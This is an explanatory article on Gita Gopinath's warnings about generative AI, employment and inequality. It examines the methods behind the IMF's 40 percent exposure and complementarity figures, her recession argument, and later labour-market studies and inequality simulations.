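# Gita Gopinath on generative AI, jobs and inequality

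## What Gopinath said, and what it means for a job to be exposed to AI

Gita Gopinath is an Indian-American professor of economics at Harvard University. In 2019 she became the first woman to serve as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the world economy. She was the IMF's First Deputy Managing Director, its second-highest post, from January 2022 to August 2025.

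From 2023 onward, Gopinath spoke often about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that learn from very large amounts of data to produce new text, images or code. She thought the technology could lift productivity growth, which had been weak for more than a decade, but could also displace many workers, widen income gaps within countries and leave poor countries further behind. Much of her case relies on an IMF statistic that about 40 percent of the world's jobs are "exposed" to AI. Exposure here means the overlap between the abilities an occupation needs and what AI can do. A worker in an exposed job may gain or lose from AI.

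### Her statements, 2023 to 2026

Gopinath had set out her main themes by the summer of 2023. On 5 June, she spoke at the University of Glasgow at an event for the 300th anniversary of Adam Smith's birth. In the speech, *The Power and Perils of the “Artificial Hand”*, Gopinath (2023) compared generative AI with the Industrial Revolution and warned that AI's net effect on employment might not be positive. She cited a study of customer-service agents whose productivity rose 14 percent with an AI assistant, but also outside researchers who thought two-thirds of US occupations could be vulnerable to some form of automation. The next day, in *The IMF’s No. 2 official says experts were wrong to ignore lost jobs*, Prakash (2023) reported Gopinath's view that governments did not have "the luxury of time" to regulate AI.

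In *Harnessing AI for Global Good*, a December 2023 essay for the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, Gopinath (2023) argued that AI would complement some workers and substitute for others, that nobody yet knew how the two forces would balance, and that countries needed a common set of principles for governing the technology. On 16 January 2024, she was at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Sharma (2024), in *Artificial intelligence won't have widespread impact on India's labour market, but*, she told an Indian business channel that about 40 percent of jobs globally were "vulnerable", about half of them in a way that would help the worker.

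In spring 2024 Gopinath turned to a narrower subject, the next recession. The IMF's *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024) is the text of a speech she gave at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva on 30 May 2024. She argued that AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a deep and prolonged crisis through labour markets, financial markets and supply chains. She said 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies were "at risk of being replaced by AI", a figure that covers only some of the exposed jobs, and stressed at the end that she was outlining "a significant risk, not making a prediction". She returned to the point at the Fortune Global Forum in New York on 12 November 2024. Confino (2024) reported in *Recession could create an ‘abrupt shift’ in AI adoption* that she told the audience profitable companies hold on to workers, so the absence of layoffs in good times is poor evidence about what will happen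 in bad ones.

Her 2025 statements on AI and work are shorter and milder. At Davos that January, she said on the World Economic Forum's podcast that AI might, if it did really well, add 0.8 percentage points to world growth, which was then about 3 percent. She said there would be "some job losses" and that countries should build digital infrastructure, retrain people and strengthen their safety nets. The same week, she gave an Indian broadcaster the full range of the IMF's productivity estimates, 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year. Her own list of appearances, Gopinath (2026), in *Media*, has one more item on the subject, "IMF on AI: How to protect workers and invest in digital infrastructure", which LinkedIn News ran on 24 October 2025, after she had left the IMF.

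Gopinath repeated her recession warning at a Harvard symposium in 2026. New India Abroad's *Gita Gopinath warns AI could deepen job losses* reports her saying that if a recession came in the next few years, AI could cause job losses far exceeding those after the 2008 financial crisis. She also discussed "jobless growth" early that year, in an interview in the World Economic Forum's *Gita Gopinath on the global economy to expect in 2026*.

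### Where the 40 percent comes from

The 40 percent figure comes from *Gen-AI*, a staff discussion note by eight IMF economists (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024). Gopinath was not one of them. The Fund released the note on 14 January 2024, two days before her Davos interview. The IMF publishes such notes "to elicit comments and to encourage debate", and each has a disclaimer that the views in it belong to the authors and do not necessarily represent those of the Fund, its Executive Board or its management. Gopinath was part of that management, so when she said "our estimate" in Davos, she gave the number a more official standing than the disclaimer allows. Fortune (2024) wrongly described the January report as "authored by Georgieva", the IMF's managing director, who was not one of the eight either.

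The method has several steps. Cazzaniga and colleagues begin, as labour economists usually do, by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks and asking which of them a technology could replace or support. To put a number on this they borrow an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. Felten and his co-authors took 10 applications of AI, image recognition and translation among them, and 52 human abilities, from oral comprehension to manual dexterity. They scored how closely the applications correspond to each ability. Then, for every occupation, they averaged the scores, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in that job and that the job demands at the highest level:

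exposure of an occupation = Σ (AI overlap with the ability × importance × complexity) ÷ Σ (importance × complexity)

Both sums run over the 52 abilities. The importance and complexity ratings come from O*NET, a US database that describes what workers in each occupation do.

The resulting score has no natural unit. Researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and an occupation that scores 0.8 ranks above one that scores 0.6. A score of 0.8 does not mean that AI can do 80 percent of the job. A high score does not imply harm, either. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, October 2023), the working paper that laid the groundwork for the staff note, describes the concept as "purposely" agnostic on whether AI would help the worker or take over the work. Judges and telemarketers both rank high, and researchers need a second index, which measures complementarity,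 to distinguish them.

Cazzaniga and colleagues then counted an occupation as highly exposed if its score was above the median, the midpoint of the ranked scores. To count workers, they applied their labels to employment figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, which keeps figures for most countries in a common classification of occupations. They used data for 142 countries, divided into 72 broad occupational groups, though their annex lists only 125 countries for the headline shares. For six countries with good survey data, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India, they used a finer breakdown of up to 436 occupations.

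By this count, roughly four in ten of the world's workers have highly exposed jobs. Advanced economies have the largest share, at 60 percent, followed by emerging market economies at 40 percent and low-income countries at 26 percent, largely because office and professional work is more common in rich countries. These averages weight countries by their working-age population. Individual countries vary widely, from about 46 to 78 percent among advanced economies and from about 4 to 46 percent among low-income countries.

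### What a median cut-off can and cannot show

To see the role of the median, suppose the world has six occupations and two countries with 100 workers each.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Workers in country A | Workers in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.80 | 20 | 5 |
| Office clerk | 0.75 | 25 | 10 |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 15 | 11 |
| Driver | 0.40 | 15 | 14 |
| Builder | 0.25 | 15 | 20 |
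| Farm worker | 0.10 | 10 | 40 |

The median score is 0.50, halfway between the teacher's score and the driver's. Accountants, clerks and teachers are therefore highly exposed. They make up 60 percent of workers in country A and 26 percent in country B.

If AI were only half as capable and every score halved, the teacher would drop to 0.30, the driver to 0.20 and the median to 0.25. The same three occupations would still be above the median, so the shares would stay at 60 and 26 percent. With a fixed threshold of 0.50, both shares would have fallen to zero. The shares do depend on which occupations people work in. If 20 of country B's farm workers became office clerks, its share would rise from 26 to 46 percent without any change in AI.

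Because the cutoff is the median, about half of all occupations count as "highly exposed" regardless of what AI can do. The same procedure would have put half of them above the line with the AI of 1990. The worldwide figure of 40 percent therefore means that 40 percent of workers hold jobs in the upper half of a ranking. That is still useful for comparing countries, or groups of workers within a country, and Cazzaniga and colleagues write that their measures offer "only a relative interpretation". But elsewhere they describe low-exposure occupations as having "minimal or no potential for AI application", which is a claim about an absolute level that a median cannot establish.

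The index also predates generative AI, the subject of the note. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* recalculated the scores with new ratings because the originals reflected the AI models of 2018, years before ChatGPT. The ranking may have held up reasonably well, since Felten and his co-authors already linked AI mostly to cognitive abilities, but the original scores could not account for the abilities language models gained later.

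Cazzaniga and colleagues list other limits. They hold the size of each sector and the tasks within each occupation fixed, so they consider their results more relevant to the short and medium term than to the long run, when people change jobs and the tasks within those jobs change. They assume that AI affects everyone in an occupation in the same way. They also assume that an occupation involves much the same tasks everywhere, so they apply an American description of a clerk's work to a clerk in Malawi. They do not estimate how fast firms will adopt AI or what adoption will cost them. They compare the uncertainty to that surrounding the arrival of electricity.

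Even before ChatGPT, there was also some reason to doubt that exposure alone predicts much about employment. A 2022 study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, adapted the same Felten index to 23 countries and found no clear relationship between exposure and employment growth. Among occupations that use computers heavily, the more exposed ones had grown faster. The study tested an earlier generation of AI, so it can't show what generative AI will do, but it is a good reason not to treat a high share of exposed jobs as a forecast of unemployment.

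### Her wording and the headlines

Gopinath's own wording matches the research fairly well. She was using a 60 percent figure before the staff note existed. In the December 2023 essay, she wrote that "at least 60 percent" of employment in the United States and the United Kingdom was in high-exposure occupations. She took this from the working paper by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who had studied those two countries and four emerging markets. "High-exposure occupations" is the accurate term, and it comes from their paper.

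At Davos she was less exact. She used the word "vulnerable", which suggests harm in a way that "exposed" does not, though she immediately added that being vulnerable need not be a bad thing. She also put India's exposure at around 30 percent, while Cazzaniga and colleagues put it at 26. That is a small slip for a live interview, and her essay had correctly said "less than 30 percent". In January 2025, she gave the correct figure of 26 percent in NDTV's *26% Of India's Workforce Exposed To AI, But*, and said slightly more than half of those workers were likely to benefit.

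Georgieva, Gopinath's superior, used the number more loosely. In May 2024 she told an event in Zurich that AI was likely to affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent worldwide "in the next two years", according to Reuters' *IMF chief* (2024). The staff note does not support a time limit and describes the pace of adoption as difficult to foresee. In October 2026, five months after the two years ended, Georgieva wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that there was so far "no apparent impact on the job market". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because AI can affect a job without eliminating it. But she had also spoken of a "tsunami" in Zurich, and her listeners there would hardly have expected the later statement.

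Some news outlets treated exposure as a count of jobs in danger. Invezz (2024) covered Gopinath's Geneva speech under a headline that said over 50 percent of the world's jobs were at risk. She gave no such figure; her estimates for the three country groups were 30, 20 and 18 percent. Someone may have added two of them together, but shares of different populations can't be added that way. The full headline of International Business Times UK's *Graduates Face AI Job Crisis* (2026) said the IMF had warned that AI could "wipe out" entry-level jobs, but the summary underneath said only that AI could "affect" 40 percent of jobs and might reduce openings for graduates.

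### Why newer estimates are lower

The best-known alternative estimate comes from the ILO. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and jobs*, put exposure at 34 percent of employment in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. The worldwide figure is one in four. In its announcement, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO says jobs are more likely to be transformed than replaced. Only 3.3 percent of workers are in the most exposed category, according to Párraga Pérez's (2025) summary for a European Union skills platform, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*.

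The IMF's 40 percent and the ILO's 25 percent measure different things, so the drop does not mean that the danger receded between 2024 and 2025. The ILO researchers, working with a Polish research institute, scored tasks, whereas Felten and his co-authors had scored abilities. They took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national classification of occupations and combined a survey of 1,640 workers with expert review and AI modelling to judge how feasible it would be to automate each task with generative AI. An occupation's category depends on the average score of its tasks and on how widely the scores vary. Occupations whose tasks nearly all score high go into the top band of exposure, those with a mix of high and low scores go into a lower band, and two further categories cover jobs with little or no exposure. The threshold applies to an occupation's score rather than its rank, so half of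 all occupations need not fall above it. The ILO index also covers only generative AI, whereas the ten applications behind the IMF figure span AI more broadly.

The IMF and the ILO researchers also define "low-income countries" differently. The IMF includes Bangladesh and Kenya in its note, but the ILO researchers use the World Bank's income bands, which place both in the lower-middle group, where the ILO estimate is 20 percent. This difference explains part of the gap between the IMF's 26 percent and the ILO's 11 percent for low-income countries.

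In a March 2026 follow-up, *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler questioned the assumption that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. They first applied the ILO index to surveys of individual workers and estimated exposure at about 32 percent in high-income countries and 15 percent in low-income ones, close to the earlier results. They then looked at skills surveys from 46 countries, which ask people what they do at work. Workers in developing countries reported substantially less of the non-routine analytical work that generative AI is best at, even when they had the same job title as workers in rich countries. *Disruption without Dividend?* concludes that standard measures overstate exposure in poorer economies. This criticism applies to the researchers' own ILO index as well as to the IMF's, and it weakens the IMF's figure of 26 percent for low-income countries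 much more than its 60 percent for advanced ones.

*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an IMF staff note from January 2026, still sorts occupations by exposure and complementarity. It links the spread of AI-related skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. Georgieva's October 2026 article repeats the 40 and 60 percent figures, citing the 2024 note. It also gives more direct evidence from IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 percent. The size of that decline can change as AI improves, but recalculating the 40 percent figure with the AI of 2026 would barely have changed it unless the ranking of occupations had shifted or people had moved between them.

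## Jobs that AI may help and jobs it may replace

Exposure scores do not distinguish judges from telemarketers, so Cazzaniga and colleagues also used an index of complementarity, which measures how likely AI is to make an exposed worker more productive because a human has to stay in charge of the work. Gopinath relied on this index when she said at Davos that about half of the exposed jobs stood to benefit, and when she warned in Geneva later that spring about jobs "at risk of being replaced".

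### How the complementarity index works

Pizzinelli and colleagues built the index for their 2023 working paper. They reasoned that a worker's prospects depend on more than what AI can do. People may refuse to let software pass a prison sentence, for example, however well it reads case law. From O*NET, the US occupational database behind the exposure scores, they picked 11 of the 57 "work contexts", which describe the social and physical setting of a job. They added a rating of how much education and training the job requires, because long training leaves room to teach people to work with AI. These ingredients form six components:

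- communication (face-to-face contact, public speaking)
- responsibility (for outcomes, for other people's health)
- physical conditions (working outdoors, working close to others)
- criticality (how serious an error would be, how freely and how often the worker makes decisions)
- routine (how unstructured the work is, and how little of it machines already do)
- skills (education and training)

The average of the six, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the occupation's complementarity score, θ. Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest score, 0.31. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, 0.78, and the median is 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues then use θ to discount the exposure score:

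adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

An occupation with an exposure score of 0.80 and a θ of 0.70 has an adjusted exposure of 0.80 × 0.61, or about 0.49. With the same exposure score but a θ of 0.40, the result is 0.80 × 0.91, or about 0.73. Among broad occupational groups, clerical workers have the highest adjusted exposure, while managers and professionals rank much lower than they do before the adjustment.

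For their headline figures, Cazzaniga and colleagues simply split occupations at the median θ, calling complementarity high above it and low below it. Judges have high exposure because AI is good at analysing text, and high complementarity because society is unlikely, for now, to let an unsupervised machine make rulings. Most clerical workers have high exposure and low complementarity, as do telemarketers, whose main duties, such as describing products and recording customers' details, AI can easily take over. Jobs with low exposure form one group whatever their θ, because AI is less relevant to them.

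Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they used judgement to choose the contexts. They left out one component at a time to check whether any had too much influence, and were satisfied that none did. This tests whether the index is stable, but not whether people in high-scoring jobs actually do better once AI arrives. The sorting of jobs can also be uncertain. Pizzinelli and colleagues put surgeons in the low-exposure group, while Cazzaniga and colleagues, using the same two indices, name them as an example of high exposure and high complementarity.

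Social acceptance may change too. Cazzaniga and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as AI makes fewer errors, at a different pace in each country. They note that where trained doctors are scarce, patients may welcome AI consultations that patients elsewhere would reject. The cut-off is again a median, so if people became more willing to accept unsupervised AI in every occupation, the same jobs would still count as protected.

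### Are half of the exposed jobs likely to benefit?

Cazzaniga and colleagues give the two groups as percentages of all jobs. Dividing the low-complementarity figure by total exposure gives the last column.

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low-complementarity share of exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 55% |
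| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 69% |

"About half" fairly describes advanced economies, especially the United States and the United Kingdom, where finer occupational data show a nearly even split. It is too optimistic for low-income countries, where more than two-thirds of exposed jobs have low complementarity. Professionals and managers, who tend to score high on both indices, make up a smaller part of the workforce there. Even so, low-income countries have a smaller share of their workers in exposed jobs with low complementarity, 18 percent against 33 percent in advanced economies, because so many of their workers are in jobs with little exposure to AI.

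In Geneva, Gopinath gave figures of 30, 20 and 18 percent for the same three groups. Only the last matches the staff note, and the other two are slightly lower than the note's. They are exactly half of 60 and 40, so she may have applied her rule of thumb to the two richer groups and taken the figure for the poorest from the note.

Gopinath's wording is a bigger problem than her numbers. Cazzaniga and colleagues also describe these occupations as "at risk of displacement", but when they define the category, they say that low complementarity means a relatively higher likelihood of AI replacing key tasks, and that demand for the whole occupation may fall "in more acute cases". Pizzinelli and colleagues write that neither index is suited to a headline count of workers, and that attempting an absolute number "would not be prudent at this stage". The index supports a narrower claim, that about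 a third of workers in advanced economies have jobs that are more exposed and less protected than the median occupation. The cutoff puts a job with a θ of 0.57 in the less protected group and one with 0.59 in the more protected group, but nobody knows whether AI will replace either.

The figure could also be higher than 30 percent. Cazzaniga and colleagues warn that a lawyer or manager who can't use AI may lose out even in a high-complementarity occupation. Higher productivity could also reduce the number of people employers need in some of these jobs.

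### Her argument about the next recession

The labour-market part of the Geneva speech, in the IMF's text, has four steps:

1. In good times, profitable firms invest in automation but keep their workers, even those whose work has become less valuable.
2. In a downturn, firms cut costs by letting these workers go, and afterwards many do not rehire.
3. AI threatens a wider range of jobs than earlier automation did, including skilled cognitive ones.
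4. The next recession could therefore bring unprecedented job losses and record long-term unemployment.

She also warned that AI could deepen the slump through fire sales in financial markets and forecasting errors in supply chains.

Most of her evidence was about what firms do in downturns. Citing research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, she said that nearly 90 percent of automation-related job losses in the United States since the mid-1980s had come in the first year of recessions. The published version, *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), reports that "essentially all" of the employment loss in routine occupations happened in economic downturns. These are middle-skill jobs that follow set procedures, such as much factory and office work. The paper also finds that slow hiring in these occupations could account for the jobless recoveries of recent decades, in which output recovered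 but employment lagged.

Her figure is about right, but "automation-related" is her own description. Jaimovich and Siu measured employment in routine occupations, and those jobs can also disappear because firms move them abroad. The historical record is also short, since the United States had only three recessions between the mid-1980s and the paper's publication, beginning in 1990, 2001 and 2007.

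Evidence from other countries is less favourable to her argument. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011, with data on 28 industries in each country. They reasoned that if technology causes jobless recoveries, employment should have recovered more slowly after 1985, when computers were spreading, and most slowly in industries with a lot of routine work. Output did recover more slowly after 1985, but employment did not do so by a statistically significant amount. Industries with a lot of routine work did no worse than others, nor did industries more open to industrial robots. In one of their checks, however, industries that relied heavily on computing equipment had somewhat slower job growth in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second.

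For the United States alone, Graetz and Michaels confirmed the pattern that Jaimovich and Siu had found. Routine-intensive industries had weaker recoveries after 1985. In the first year after a recession, an industry one standard deviation more routine than average lost about 2 percentage points of growth in hours worked, relative to the earlier pattern. Across all 17 countries, the equivalent effect was about a tenth as large and indistinguishable from zero.

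This is hard to reconcile with Gopinath's claim in Geneva that the loss of routine jobs had driven the jobless recovery after 2008 in Western Europe as well as in the United States. Graetz and Michaels pooled that recovery with earlier ones, and their data stop in 2011, so she may still be right about that episode. But rich countries adopted much the same technologies, and most did not follow the American pattern. Graetz and Michaels suggest that American policies and institutions might explain the difference. For example, the decline of unions may have made it easier for firms to replace workers in a slump. If so, the damage from an AI-era recession would depend heavily on a country's labour laws as well as its share of exposed jobs.

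The claim that AI threatens a wider range of jobs rests on the complementarity index and has the same limits. It also assumes that a pattern found in routine work applies to accountants, analysts and other skilled staff. Firms might treat these workers differently. They are expensive to recruit and hard to replace, so employers have a reason to keep them through a short slump.

The danger she describes is plausible for the United States and more speculative elsewhere, which fits her own description of it as a risk and not a prediction. DeSmith reports in *From the Studio* that Gopinath repeated the warning at Harvard in March 2026, saying the labour market's exposure to AI was "of a much bigger magnitude" than its exposure to the automation that preceded the 2008 crisis. The panel met shortly after a war with Iran broke out and raised oil prices. Gopinath thought the war would take about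 0.1 percentage points off world growth if it ended within four weeks, so she wasn't saying that the recession had arrived.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so researchers cannot yet test what happens to exposed workers in a downturn now that generative AI is available. They can check whether employers have already begun to replace people with it.

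The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. The August 2026 revision covers a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each task, and compare employment by age.

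Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Cazzaniga and colleagues had expected roughly the opposite, that younger workers would adapt more easily and older ones would struggle.

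The gap grew from 15 percent, in data up to July 2025, to 19 percent eleven months later. Both figures are plain comparisons that do not adjust for changes at individual firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) did make that adjustment when they reported a relative decline of 16 percent in November 2025, after a first estimate of 13 percent that August. Comparing the 19 percent with those adjusted figures would overstate the increase.

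Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, they add that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the most popular rival explanation. It also persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

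The study's data on how people use the AI model Claude are the most relevant to the IMF's distinction. The declines among young workers occurred mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Where people use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This supports the general idea that AI helps some exposed workers and replaces others, but it does not validate the IMF's index, which ranks occupations by their social setting and training needs, not by how people use AI.

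The study also partly supports Gopinath's view that profitable firms hold on to their staff in good times. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more workers left or lost their jobs. But the finding also means that AI could reduce employment without a recession or a wave of layoffs, a possibility her Geneva argument leaves out. Cazzaniga and colleagues cite research showing that routine occupations shrank in a similar way, mostly because fewer jobless people moved into them.

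Workers as a whole show little sign of displacement. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These figures somewhat overstate job growth because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that three other studies from 2025, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and co-authors, also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

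Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. The overall unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. McCrory's result is also compatible with the Stanford one, because US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer therefore does not count as an unemployed programmer.

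Neither result is much evidence about what will happen in the next recession. Gopinath's argument implies that employment will be healthy before a downturn, but it would look just as healthy if AI posed no threat. To test her argument, we need to see whether firms in the next recession lay off more people in low-complementarity jobs than in other jobs, and whether they hire them back.

### Her proposals for workers

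Gopinath wanted governments to act before a recession, because high debt and low growth would leave them little room to help once one began. Her proposals for workers concerned taxes, unemployment insurance and training.

Gopinath cited IMF research finding that tax systems in countries including the United States, Germany and Singapore put a lower effective rate on new software and equipment that tends to replace workers than on the kinds that tend to complement them. She accepted that this might be justified if automation brought large enough benefits to society, but doubted that it did, given the risks to jobs. She asked governments to reconsider these incentives, but said she was not calling for a special tax on AI. Her proposal is modest and easier to defend than a robot tax, but it may be difficult to apply to generative AI because the same chatbot subscription may replace one employee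 and assist another.

She also argued for unemployment insurance that covers more people, pays more and stays with workers when they change jobs. She suggested considering wage insurance too, which typically covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. IMF research, then unpublished, indicated that generous benefits could soften the fall in wages from automation by giving people time to find a suitable job. But Graetz and Michaels cite work by Mitman and Rabinovich, who argue that extended unemployment benefits slowed job growth in American recoveries because people held out for higher pay. Both effects come from people taking longer to accept a job, and which is larger probably depends on how many suitable jobs there are to wait for.

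Unemployment insurance would also do little for young people, the group with the clearest losses so far, because it normally requires a work record, which those who have never been hired do not have. Training could reach them. Gopinath called for heavier investment in training, especially in emerging market and developing economies, and praised Singapore for giving every adult an unconditional training grant. She said training was necessary but would not be enough.

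Past job changes suggest why. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that in Brazil and the United Kingdom, more than a third of college-educated workers who left exposed, low-complementarity occupations moved into high-complementarity ones. Workers without a degree made that move less often. A short course would have to provide some of what a university education provides, and do so during a recession, when employers have fewer openings.

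## Inequality within countries

Economists who argue about AI and inequality may mean wage inequality, wealth inequality or the labour share. Wage inequality is the gap between high and low earners. Wealth inequality concerns what people own, such as houses, pensions and shares. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. These can move in different directions. If AI lowered the salaries of well-paid professionals but raised the value of their shares, wage inequality would fall while wealth inequality rose.

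In Glasgow in June 2023, Gopinath cited studies suggesting that AI could put downward pressure on pay in high-paying jobs, and others suggesting it could flatten firms' hierarchies, with more junior workers and fewer middle managers and senior staff. By December her emphasis had changed, and she expected a more "polarized" outcome in advanced economies, with many workers affected and "only a fraction likely to reap the maximum productivity benefits". Between those dates, Pizzinelli and colleagues published their work on complementarity. Gopinath's two views are compatible, since AI could lower pay in some professions and raise it in others, but they imply that different workers would gain.

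### Two studies in which weaker workers gained most

The best evidence that AI narrows inequality comes from two studies that Gopinath cited for their average productivity gains. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. The agents resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, the figure Gopinath had quoted in Glasgow. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced and skilled barely changed. The researchers found signs that the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits to everyone else. In the published version, which covers 5,172 agents, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) put the average gain at 15 percent and found that the top agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

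The second study, Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, was a randomised experiment from early 2023. Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to complete two short writing tasks from their own line of work. Half could use ChatGPT on the second task. Experienced people in the same occupations then graded the results without knowing who had used it. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent.

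With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task raised their grades by one to two points on a seven-point scale and finished about ten minutes sooner. Those who had done well saved as much time, but their grades stayed the same. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so a participant's own writing ability mattered much less.

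One reason is that many participants did little of the writing. A third of those with access said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and most of the others edited for only a few minutes. Their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. Noy and Zhang say it is unclear whether this means ChatGPT will replace such workers or assist them. They also point out that the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because the tasks called for clear, generic prose and required no knowledge of a particular company.

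Danielle Li, one of the customer-support researchers, told MIT Sloan that generative AI seems able to decrease "inequality in productivity", which is different from inequality in pay. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger notes that many people have read such studies as evidence that AI will reduce economic inequality, and questions that inference. Both studies compare people doing the same kind of work, so they provide little evidence about the gap between a support agent and a surgeon. They also don't measure how employers respond. Noy and Zhang ask whether a firm would produce its advertising with one senior manager directing ChatGPT or with ten junior staff writing prompts and editing the output. The first arrangement would leave the junior staff without jobs, however much ChatGPT had improved their work.

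Hiring since then looks more like the first arrangement. Young people's employment has declined in exposed American occupations, the opposite of what Gopinath's flatter hierarchies would lead us to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study that similarly found that highly exposed firms slowed their hiring after ChatGPT's release, especially for junior positions.

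### Who holds the jobs that AI may help

The IMF staff note supports Gopinath's later view. Cazzaniga and colleagues ranked workers by income in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. AI is more likely to replace workers in exposed jobs with low complementarity. The share of workers in these jobs was broadly similar from the poorest tenth to the richest, though it rose slightly with income in the emerging markets. Earlier automation had threatened middle-income workers most. Exposed jobs with high complementarity, where AI is more likely to help, were concentrated near the top of the income range, most strongly in countries such as India. In the United Kingdom, complementarity stopped rising before the highest incomes.

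Graduates are also more exposed, and they are especially likely to hold jobs that AI may help. In most of the six countries, women are more exposed than men, but their exposed jobs are split about equally between those AI may help and those it is less likely to help, so women face both more risk and more opportunity. These findings describe the jobs people already hold and do not show how wages will change.

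### The IMF's simulations

To estimate the effect on incomes, Cazzaniga and colleagues used a model of the British economy in which people differ in both earnings and assets, and firms can assign tasks to workers or to capital, which includes AI. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, describe the model in full. All three also worked on the staff note. They give the wage in each group of workers as:

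wage = (1 − α) × η × Y ÷ ℓ

Here α is the share of the group's tasks that capital performs, η is the weight of the group's work in the economy, Y is total output and ℓ is the amount of labour in the group. Displacement raises α, which lowers the wage. Complementarity raises η for workers AI assists. Higher productivity raises Y, which lifts all wages.

Suppose capital's share of an accountant's tasks rises from 40 to 46 percent. The accountant's share falls from 60 to 54 percent, which lowers the wage by 10 percent. If total output also grows by 10 percent, the wage ends up 1 percent below where it began. If η then rises by 5 percent, the wage ends up about 4 percent above where it began. But the η weights of all groups must add up to one, so a higher η for some workers means a lower one for others.

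In each of the staff note's three scenarios, the labour share falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2014.

- If complementarity is low, output grows by almost 10 percent. Displacement cuts wages at the top, so wage inequality falls.
- If complementarity is high, output grows by about as much, but wage inequality rises. Total income falls by 2 percent for low-income workers and rises by almost 8 percent at the top.
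- If both complementarity and productivity gains are high, output grows by 16 percent and everyone's income rises, by 2 percent at the bottom and almost 14 percent at the top.

Top earners gain overall even in the first scenario, where their wages fall, because they own most of the assets and AI raises the return on capital. Interest rates rise by almost 0.4 percentage points in all three scenarios.

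Several of these results depend heavily on assumptions. The economists chose the fall in the labour share in advance. When more income goes to capital, the people who own most of it usually get richer, so the rise in wealth inequality follows almost directly from that choice. The scenario in which everyone gains requires AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to workers' productivity growth for ten years. That figure is the top of the range of estimates Gopinath gave at Davos in January 2026, which ran from 0.1 to 1.5.

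The model also has no unemployment. Workers can lose tasks and pay but not their jobs, and they cannot change occupation. The model therefore leaves out the mass layoffs Gopinath warned about in Geneva and any new occupations AI might create.

### Narrower wage gaps and wider wealth gaps

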